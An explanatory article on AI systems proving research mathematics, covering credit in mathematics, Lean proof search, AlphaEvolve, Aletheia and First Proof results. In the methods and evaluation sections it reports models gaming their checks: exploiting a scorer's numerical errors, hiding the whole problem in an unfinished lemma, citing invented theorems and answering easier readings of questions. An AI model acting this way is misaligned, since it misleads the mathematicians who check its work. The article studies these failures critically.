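# Research Mathematics Done by AI, and What Counts as a Significant Contribution

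## What counted as a contribution to mathematics before AI could prove theorems?

Research mathematics is the search for new true statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, and for proofs of them. Until 2025 people did nearly all of this work, sometimes using computers for heavy calculation. Since then AI systems have settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, including, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the spacing of the prime numbers. One can ask whether any such result is true, whether anyone understands it, and whether it matters. Mathematicians seldom had to ask these questions separately before, because whoever found a proof nearly always understood it, and people rarely spent years on a problem that nobody cared about.

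### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A puzzle about dinner guests illustrates most of the terms. Any two guests either know each other or are strangers. After a few small dinners, someone might guess that any five guests must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A precise guess like this, based on partial evidence, is a *conjecture*. This one is false. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbours, any three of them include a pair who know each other and a pair who are strangers, so neither kind of trio exists. This seating is a *counterexample*, a specific object that shows a general claim is false.

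Among any six guests, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. Tao, in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), uses this as the small case of Ramsey's theorem, which is roughly the statement that complete disorder is impossible. One guest, Ann, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. If she knows three, and two of those three know each other, then they and Ann all know each other. If no two of the three know each other, they are all strangers. If Ann is instead a stranger to three, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped. This is a *proof*, an argument in which every step follows from definitions, earlier results or previous steps. A statement with a proof is a *theorem*.

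An *open problem* is a precise question with no known answer in the literature. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but he could not prove that the method always ends up there. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that nobody else could either for 42 years. Calling a problem open doesn't indicate how hard it is, though, because the term covers both questions that defeated generations of specialists and questions that nobody has seriously tried to answer.

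### From an idea to the literature

Mathematicians usually explain a new proof to each other before they write it down. William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, described the stages in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in the same subfield in minutes. A talk to a roomful of specialists takes an hour. The paper runs to 15 or 20 pages, and the same specialists need hours or days to read it, because it leaves out the gestures, sketches and interruptions, and they must turn the symbols back into ideas.

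The authors post the paper online as a *preprint*, a version that no journal has checked, and submit it to a journal. The editor sends it to *referees*, other specialists who look for errors, ask the authors about doubtful steps and advise on whether to publish. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that referees do this voluntarily and largely without credit. He thinks the most valuable stage is a slower one after publication, when other mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find a better proof and work it into textbooks.

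How reliable is the outcome? Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), wrote that papers in the core refereed journals are nearly always sound, which lets others build on them without rechecking. Thurston remembered something messier. As a graduate student he met published theorems that specialists knew to be false, and accepted facts for which there might be no written source at all. In his view people are poor at checking formal correctness and good at sensing where an argument is weak. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe on the strength of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. (The first version did have a gap, which Wiles closed with Richard Taylor in 1994.)

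Both descriptions can be right if the reliability comes from people more than from documents. Thurston defended his own most disputed theorem this way, saying he had a complete flow of ideas and could produce the details when someone wanted them. Refereeing relied on each paper having an author who understood the argument and would have to answer for it.

### Why the first proof earned the credit

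Mathematicians' careers depend on which theorems they can prove and how many, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). Doctoral students are expected to find a new theorem for their thesis. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) notes that theorems can later affect hiring, fellowships, grants and invitations. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares credibility to a currency that mathematicians earn by proving difficult new results and can only then spend on conjectures or philosophy.

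Proofs counted for more than good questions or clear explanations partly because mathematicians can agree about proofs. Referees who disagree over a proof can go to the line in dispute, but they have no procedure for settling whether a definition is illuminating. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), observed that mathematicians have coordinated heavily around evaluating proofs and have few ways to agree on anything else. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that giving priority to proofs reduced arbitrariness and helped guard against nepotism.

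Being first mattered because, as Jaffe and Quinn put it, mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result. Jaffe and Quinn wanted the main share of the credit to go to whoever supplies the rigorous proof, since otherwise nobody has a reason to do the hard checking after a famous colleague has announced the answer. Bessis, for example, announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote down the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

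Reserving credit for the final prover is unfair to the person who saw what to prove. André Weil formulated conjectures that guided algebraic geometry for decades, and Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne carried out the programme. One reply in *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”* (1994) objected that Jaffe and Quinn reserve their praise for the final prover, although Weil surely deserves considerable credit for the whole conception.

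Giving credit mainly for theorems was often less unfair in practice than it sounds, because a hard theorem was good evidence of other achievements. Bessis made his name by proving a classical conjecture in his field, but he considers two definitions from a preprint he never submitted to a journal to be better mathematics. One of those definitions made the proof possible, so the credit for the theorem still went to the right person. Tao argues more generally in his 2026 essay that solving problems, building theories and training students historically went together, so one of these goals could stand in for the others. Work that produced no theorems of its own got little recognition. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy, for example, dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds" in a passage that Bessis quotes.

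### Thurston's answer: human understanding

Thurston rejected the premise that what mathematicians produce is theorems. He thought the right question was how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and he illustrated it with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, which caused years of argument. Thurston believed that few of the critics doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand why it was true, which the calculation did not help them do.

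His main evidence is a comparison of two periods in his career. In the first he worked on foliations, which are roughly ways of filling a space with layers like the pages of a book. He proved dramatic theorems quickly and published the most important in a dense style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Newcomers could not learn the background from his papers and saw little credit left to win, though he thought interesting questions remained.

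When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he did the reverse. He taught his ways of thinking, mailed lecture notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Others found their own proofs, and the subject thrived. He concluded that the emphasis on "theorem-credits" slows mathematics down, and compared it to judging footballers only by whether they score.

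Thurston's account is one man's recollection of two fields that differed in many ways, and he had a stake in the argument. Jaffe and Quinn had described his theorem on three-dimensional spaces as a claim without a full published proof, and as a roadblock for many investigators. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, remark that readers who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power may get enough from informal channels, but should be careful about assuming that others can. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, warn more generally that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice vary and change, so quoting a famous one settles little. Still, Thurston's account explains why a field could decline while its list of proved results was growing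 fast, which the theorem count cannot explain.

### Tao's answer: many kinds of merit

In a 2007 essay, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, listed 21 kinds of good mathematics and ended the list with "etc., etc." The first entry is solving a major problem, and others include rigour, a unifying theory, a lucid survey, a lemma that others will reuse, and a fruitful set of conjectures. Tao sees no agreed way of ranking them and thinks the right priorities depend on the state of a field. One field may need solutions to its problems, while another needs a framework to organise its existing results. He also warns against pursuing one merit alone, because a field can be in decline even while its researchers are busy solving unrelated problems by ad hoc methods.

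His case study is Szemerédi's theorem. It guarantees that any set of whole numbers that makes up a positive fraction of them all in the long run contains evenly spaced runs, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured this in 1936. The first progress was a series of counterexamples to stronger versions of the claim, and these also showed that a class of elementary methods could not work. Klaus Roth then proved the case of runs of three, and in 1975 Endre Szemerédi proved the full statement. Along the way he found a tool for approximating huge networks by simple ones, which turned out to have many uses elsewhere.

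Szemerédi's theorem had already been proved when Hillel Furstenberg found another proof through the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Timothy Gowers later found one through Fourier analysis, and a further proof came out of the theory of hypergraphs. If proofs only certified truth, these later ones would be redundant, and *Mathematical understanding* starts from that puzzle. Each proof brought new methods, and Ben Green and Terence Tao used several of them to show that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of every length. One ingredient of their proof came from a paper that had been retracted because of an unrelated error. Tao notes that a piece of mathematics does not absolutely have to be correct in every detail to be useful to later rigorous work.

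Tao concludes that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and generates more good mathematics of other kinds. This is persuasive for Szemerédi's theorem, which he could judge with seventy years of hindsight and had helped to develop himself. It is much less useful to a hiring committee in the week a proof appears, and Tao admits that it is difficult to predict what a result will lead to.

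### Language models and proof assistants

A *language model* is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can write long chains of reasoning, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. Its output can read like a proof but still be wrong. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. For example, it might run code, read the result and choose its next step without a person typing each instruction.

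A *proof assistant* is software in which definitions, statements and proofs take the form of code, and which checks every logical step. *Lean* is the one that mathematicians and AI laboratories use most. A complete Lean theorem can be as short as this:

`theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. Here the proof is just `rfl`, which is valid if both sides compute to the same value. The *kernel*, the small trusted part of Lean that accepts or rejects each proof, does the computation and accepts this one. It would reject the proof if the 4 were changed to a 5. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the code, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one.

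*Formalisation*, the rewriting of ordinary mathematics in a formal language, used to look hopeless on a large scale. Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he expected useful programs before long. He foresaw trouble agreeing on compatible definitions, and imagined international standards commissions arguing over them. *Mathlib*, the community's shared library of mathematics formalised in Lean, addresses this problem in practice by giving its users one common set of definitions to build on.

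### From the olympiad to November 2026

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for pre-university students, made many mathematicians pay attention to AI. Each country's team of six attempts six problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing on the sixth (Willison 2025, post on the Gemini result). OpenAI said its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (statement reproduced in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Former medallists graded that model's answers, while the olympiad's president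 confirmed Google's score (TweakTown, *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*). A year earlier Google's entry had scored 28 points, enough for silver, using an approach that needed the problems in a formal language (Maginative, *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*). Olympiad problems have known answers, so the scores left it unclear how such models would do on open problems.

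In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle Nesterov's question from 1983. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge, which Quanta Magazine also describes, gave AI systems ten research-level questions, and a second batch had followed by June. Tao gave the lecture behind his 2026 essay at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October, according to *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026). By November 4 Lehalle (2026) had written about formally verified AI proofs of celebrated open problems in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

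## How does an AI system find a proof?

A language model's proof can read well and still be wrong. AI laboratories' methods differ mainly in how they catch these errors. Some rely on the model's own reasoning or a second call to the same model, while others use the Lean kernel or a short program that scores each attempt.

### One long run from a single prompt

In the simplest method, a mathematician types the problem into a model. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, trying one approach after another, until it gives a final answer or reaches its computing limit. No other program checks the result. Some systems, such as Google's Gemini Deep Think, pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel, but the user still types one prompt and gets one reply.

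Longer runs help up to a point. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, tested Deep Think on 30 olympiad-style problems, running it once per problem at each level of computing power. Accuracy rose substantially as computing power grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Because of better training, the January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the computing power of the July 2025 version to reach the same accuracy. It could also solve the sixth problem of the 2025 olympiad, which neither Google's nor OpenAI's model had solved, although by then the problem had been public for six months.

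Accuracy on doctoral-level exercises rose in the same way but stayed much lower. Mathematicians who assessed the model thought its mistakes and invented facts limited its use for the longer arguments that research needs. Feng and colleagues concluded that more computing power alone would not be enough.

A model often misses its own mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that a model could spot flaws it had overlooked if it read the finished proof separately from the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may reward confident guesses, or that a long chain of reasoning may mislead the model into accepting its conclusion. They did not establish which explanation is right, but they built their next system around the observation.

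### Writing, checking and revising in ordinary language

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on top of Deep Think. It takes a problem in ordinary mathematical language, and a generator writes a candidate proof. A separate verifier looks for errors, and a reviser rewrites the proof in response. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a proof. If Aletheia reaches a preset limit on attempts first, it returns no solution.

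On the 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 95.1%, higher than Deep Think at any level of computing power. On the doctoral exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. Giving no answer instead of a wrong one helps mathematicians, because a wrong proof can take longer to read than a statement that no proof was found.

Aletheia can also search the web, because research depends on earlier papers and a model without search tends to make them up. One such model supported a claim about knots with a theorem from a paper that does not exist. Training the model to use search made it cite fake papers much less often, but it then made subtler errors. For example, it cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain.

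In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the questions of Paul Erdős. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were correct only for a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, and often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly answered the intended question, in some cases by finding the answer in an existing paper.

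So a verifier made from the same model let through about two wrong proofs for every technically correct one. It was no better at enforcing the intended meaning, since the model tended to pick whichever reading was easiest to answer. (The model behind this run was weaker than the January 2026 version.)

It is also unclear how much the loop itself added. Feng and colleagues gave the same 13 problems to Deep Think alone, which solved 8 of them using about twice the computing power per problem. It solved seven of the eight problems where Aletheia had worked out its own argument, but only one of the five whose answers Aletheia had found in the literature. Much of Aletheia's advantage may have come from finding papers. The comparison also includes only problems that Aletheia solved, so it leaves out any that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not.

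Outsiders can build the same kind of loop from public models. In *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one with models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and required a reference for every non-trivial claim. Their system produced answers to all ten questions of the First Proof challenge in minutes, but the team took hours to check one of them.

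Even that check seems to have missed a misstated problem. The question was whether a certain inequality holds for polynomials of every degree *n*. The system refuted it with the case *n* = 1, where the inequality reduces to 1 ≥ 2. But according to the system's own derivation, the formula divides by zero for every larger *n* (when the roots are distinct), so the inequality is meaningless in every case a researcher would care about. This strongly suggests that the formula was not the intended one, yet Meng and colleagues list the solution as fully verified.

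### Formal proof search

*Formal proof search* uses Lean instead of a second reader to check the proof. A person or a program first writes the statement in Lean and puts the word `sorry` where the proof should go. This placeholder lets Lean process an unfinished file, so a model can leave gaps and fill them one at a time. The proof is complete when it contains no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepts it.

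Take the claim that any whole number times the next one is even, as in 3 × 4 = 12. The input would be:

```
theorem next_even (n : Nat) : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `%` gives a remainder, so the claim is that *n*(*n* + 1) leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. A model might try *induction*, which means proving the claim for 0 and then showing that if it holds for some number *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1:

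```
theorem next_even (n : Nat) : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => omega
```

The case of 0 works, because both sides compute to 0. For the step from *k* to *k* + 1 the model has called `omega`, a standard Lean procedure for whole-number arithmetic. Lean rejects that line with this message:

```
omega could not prove the goal
```

The procedure can add unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers, but it cannot multiply two unknowns together. It therefore treats *k*(*k* + 1), which is even by assumption, and (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2), which has to be even, as two unrelated quantities. The model can repair the proof by supplying the connection between them:

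```
  | succ k ih =>
    have h : (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) = k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) := by ring
    omega
```

Here `ring`, a procedure from Mathlib, confirms the new line by multiplying out both sides. The new product is now the old one plus an even number, so `omega` can finish, and Lean accepts the proof. The error message showed only which line had failed, so the model had to work out the cause and the repair itself.

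*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind applied this method to open problems with a set of agents called AlphaProof Nexus. The basic agent runs several copies of a loop in parallel, with no communication between them. In each copy, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem, edits the file, receives Lean's feedback and edits again. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds a comment summarizing its findings, and a new session starts from the current file. After each session, a separate program checks that the model has not altered the theorem or added an assumption. All copies stop once one has a complete proof.

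The full agent has two additions. First, the model can send a gap to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to prove olympiad-level statements in Lean by trial and error. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Second, the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can check whether a proof is complete but not whether an incomplete one is promising, so a cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs, seven at a time, by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The agent turns these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and picks its next starting point from the 64 highest-rated proofs, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

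Gemini and AlphaProof worked together on Erdős problem 125. The problem is whether a positive share of the whole numbers can be written as the sum of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. In one session, AlphaProof filled all but one of the gaps in the proof. Gemini then split the remaining gap into three simpler lemmas, which AlphaProof proved.

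The full agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had put into Lean by then, with a limit of 3,000 sessions on each. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, and as a safeguard the agent first had to prove that each translated definition produced the right opening terms. The runs took hours or days, according to Aarhus University, where one of the paper's co-authors works.

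*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the nine solutions belong to only seven numbered problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Two of the nine, for example, answer parts of a question from 1970 whose third part is still open. The price per problem leaves out the money DeepMind spent on the other 344 statements, a sum that Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge was significant.

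#### Did the extra machinery matter?

Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the basic agent on the nine statements that the full agent had solved, and to their surprise it solved all nine. This result is more impressive because the test favoured the full agent by including only statements it had solved. They compared costs in detail on six of the nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two hard ones, including problem 125, but cost about twice as much as the basic agent on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. Most of the power seems to come from a strong general model that can use Lean's feedback.

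*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) found more support for this with an even simpler loop. The model had a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the same 492 conjectures this way, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, while AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44. Both cost an average of about $10 per solved conjecture. Letting models consult 476,000 mathematics papers or delegate work to other agents made no difference on a random sample of the conjectures.

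The two results differ in more than the design of the systems, though. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model used in AlphaProof Nexus. DeepMind's team also reviewed its 44 solutions by hand for mistranslated statements, while Adamczewski accepted the translations as they were, so some of the 147 may prove statements easier than the original conjectures.

#### Where it fails

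When the full agent failed, Tsoukalas and colleagues often found that it had left the whole difficulty of the problem in one gap. The model had written a helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, marked it `sorry` and proved everything else. It did this even when instructed not to. In other files, the model had left a gap for a result that it described as well known but had actually invented. Either move might fool a reader in ordinary prose, but in Lean the remaining `sorry` shows that the proof is unfinished.

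The method also depends on what Mathlib contains. If an argument uses a standard theorem that nobody has formalised, the model has to prove that theorem first. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this can take more work than the argument itself. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas where Mathlib is mature, such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation.

Another option is to find the proof in ordinary language and formalise it afterwards. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 led to a research paper, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned the paper's results into 8,513 lines of Lean. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Gauss produced about 200,000 lines to verify the prize-winning proofs of how densely spheres can pack in 8 and 24 dimensions.

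### Evolutionary search for constructions

The solution to some problems is an object, such as a network with as many links as possible or a tight packing of shapes, rather than an argument. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, suits these problems. The user supplies a simple starting program, some advice and a second program that scores results. A language model changes the better programs found so far, the scorer runs each new version, and the best versions become the basis for the next round.

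The programs usually search for the object instead of describing it directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this search mode. Each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates that needs little compute.

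The *kissing number* problem is a good example. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as anyone can confirm with coins. To look for an arrangement of *N* spheres of radius 1, Georgiev and colleagues placed their centres $x_1, \dots, x_N$ at distance 2 from the middle, so that each sphere touches the central one. They then added up the overlaps:

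$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; 2 - |x_i - x_j|)$$

Two spheres of radius 1 overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so an arrangement is valid when *L* is zero. With six coins evenly spaced around a seventh, neighbouring centres are exactly 2 apart and *L* = 0. With seven around an eighth, neighbouring centres are only about 1.74 apart, and the seven overlaps add up to about 1.85. *L* can therefore be used to find which failed attempt came closest, which a score of only "valid" or "invalid" would not allow.

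AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Because computer arithmetic is inexact, the loss was tiny but not exactly zero, and a short mathematical argument was needed to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The result is only a lower bound, and the best proven upper bound is 868, which searching for arrangements cannot reduce.

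A kissing-number search can stop once *L* is close enough to zero, but when nobody knows the best possible score, the user has to decide when to stop. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including some with known answers. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, and beating the published record on one simple problem cost a few dollars in model calls.

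The most distinctive failure is that a worthless object gets a high score. In an early experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for a function with a certain property, and the scorer estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve produced a wildly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because of errors in the estimate. In such cases, the team restricted the search to simple step functions.

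AlphaEvolve's results also depended heavily on the user. In one problem, it found only weak constructions until the team told it that a much better size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. It then found constructions of that size. Georgiev and colleagues report that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, so its discoveries are less autonomous than a description of the loop suggests.

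### Running many agents at once

All four methods let a laboratory pay for more attempts. Copies of the system can work separately, as in the basic Lean agent, or share their progress, as in the full one. In AlphaEvolve, 20 parallel processes beat a published record much sooner than 2 did, but used more model calls in total. When Tsoukalas and colleagues grouped up to ten independent provers, the share of problems solved rose, but each additional prover raised it by less.

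Adamczewski and Bloom provide the clearest account of the costs. They gave 68 hard Erdős conjectures in Lean to GPT-6 Astra, which could delegate parts of the work to subagents. It solved two with one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five, by which point all the attempts together had cost more than $220,000. The 14 successful runs, several of which solved a conjecture that had already been solved, cost less than $5,000 in total, so nearly all the money went on unsuccessful attempts.

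Repeating an attempt can still be worthwhile because luck plays a large part. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five conjectures in only one of three tries. Less evidence suggests that dividing up the work helps. Delegation made no difference in Adamczewski's OEIS tests, and the full Lean agent's savings on two hard Erdős problems came from a design with both a shared pool and AlphaProof.

### Which method suits which problem?

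| Method | Best suited to | What accepts the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single long run | Short arguments, and ideas for a mathematician to develop | Nothing outside the model | A confident error |
| Write, check and revise | Problems that draw on a wide literature | Another call to the model | A wrong proof that passes, or an answer to an easier question |
| Formal proof search | Statements that Mathlib's definitions can express | The Lean kernel | One gap that contains the whole problem |
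| Evolutionary search | Objects with a measurable quality | A scoring program | An object that exploits the scorer |

Aletheia's best result shows why natural language is still useful. Feng and colleagues asked it to calculate eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry that had come up in a paper by Feng and two co-authors. It did so without human help, using methods from a different field that the three authors did not know. Work this abstract is hard to attempt in Lean if the library lacks the definitions. But specialists have to read a natural-language proof before anyone can rely on it.

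Evolutionary search has the opposite limitation. Its answers are often easy to check, but it cannot prove that no better object exists. Crouzeix's conjecture, a proposed limit on how large certain expressions built from a matrix can be, was among the 67 problems in the AlphaEvolve study. A search can look for a matrix that breaks the limit, but failing to find one does not prove the conjecture. In August 2026 Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger posted a solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting a key lead, and that they developed and checked the final proof themselves.

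Researchers can also combine the methods. AlphaEvolve found a construction for a problem about finite grids that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. In the four-dimensional version, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. For a problem about optimisation algorithms, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the Lean agent change the algorithm's step sizes as well as the proof. The agent found new step sizes and a proof that they give a faster guaranteed rate.

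## How often do AI systems succeed when their failures are counted?

A laboratory that announces ten solved problems may have attempted twelve or ten thousand. Its *solve rate*, the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, is 83% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. In his July lecture, Tao pointed out that laboratories announce their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom list three other things he found missing from the evidence: the cost of all the attempts, the amount of help from mathematicians, and how much of each solution was already in the literature. They add that laboratories rarely run different models on the same problems, so it is hard to tell whether one model is better than another or just had easier problems.

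A success rate also depends on which problems the laboratory chose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of problems behind OpenAI's October 2026 release at about 4,000, but the rate calculated from that figure could be high if OpenAI chose questions that nobody had worked on, or near zero if it chose famous ones. The most informative tests use a list that somebody outside the laboratory fixed in advance, and they report every attempt.

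### First Proof's first batch

The eleven mathematicians behind the First Proof challenge posted such a list on February 5, 2026. They took ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, from papers they had written but not released. Each lemma had a proof of at most five pages that had never been online, so no model could have learned it in training. The team posted encrypted answers with the questions and released the answers at the end of February 13.

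*First Proof* (2026) presents its ten questions as a test of the last and best-defined stage of research, when somebody has already found the question and the framework for answering it. The team did not consider the questions a benchmark. Its rules barred people from giving an AI system any mathematical ideas, including help in isolating the core of a problem. But participants ran their own systems, and nobody checked whether they followed the rules.

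Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five answers from OpenAI's model and six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia appeared to be correct. Each system solved problems that the other did not, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten. Publicly available models solved only two in the team's own earlier tests, and groups that connected several models during the week added one more.

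Both companies had more than one try, though. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes running two versions of Aletheia on different Gemini models, with no human input while the systems worked. Both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. One got four right and the other got five. The team then used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem, and most of the experts it consulted accepted all six. Someone with only one version would have had one or two wrong answers and no indication of which they were.

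Seven experts read the answer to problem 8, and five considered it correct. The other two thought it left out too much detail. None of the seven found an error, so they were disagreeing about how much a proof may leave to the reader.

OpenAI described its attempt as a fast sprint. Its staff picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and they passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. This makes it hard to know what the model would have scored alone. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

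### Referees and rules: the second and third batches

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received the ten problems as a file and had 24 hours to work on them, with no further input from anyone. The organisers accepted only public models and *harnesses*, which are programs that call public models many times, split a problem into steps and check the results. The problems again came from mathematicians' own research, this time with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages.

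Before the final selection, the contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with a thirty-minute limit. The organisers dropped two candidates because a model had shown that the answer followed quickly from published work. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems. The batch was therefore probably harder for AI than a random set of lemmas with proofs of the same length, and a mathematician might see a higher solve rate in everyday work.

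Thirty specialists graded the answers at Harvard in early June. They did not know which system had written which answer, because the organisers had given the systems code names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three specialists read each answer, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two verdicts counted as a pass.

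| System | Main model | Passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich, Aarhus and others) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil never answered problem 6, because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until it ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model ProofCouncil mainly calls, solved that problem for $11, so ProofCouncil might well have scored seven without the server errors. Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run.

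Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer, but no single system solved seven. A mathematician who ran all four systems would have had to find 17 good answers among 39. The scores are also rough because there were only ten problems. A system with a 50% chance of solving each problem would solve seven or more about one time in six.

A solution passed if its mathematics was right or nearly right, even if a journal would not accept the paper. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and even reused his labels, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this.

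Some failures were harder to spot than a wrong calculation. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered problem 4 by citing a theorem it had invented and attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. Referees often found that answers gave the routine steps in great detail but glossed over the difficult one.

The time people spent on a problem poorly predicted how well the systems would do on it. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of work by two mathematicians, but both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness gave essentially flawless answers. Problem 4 took Guth about two weeks, at a third of his working time, but no system came close to a proof. On problem 5, which a group of three solved in four to five weeks, ProofCouncil found a different method and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

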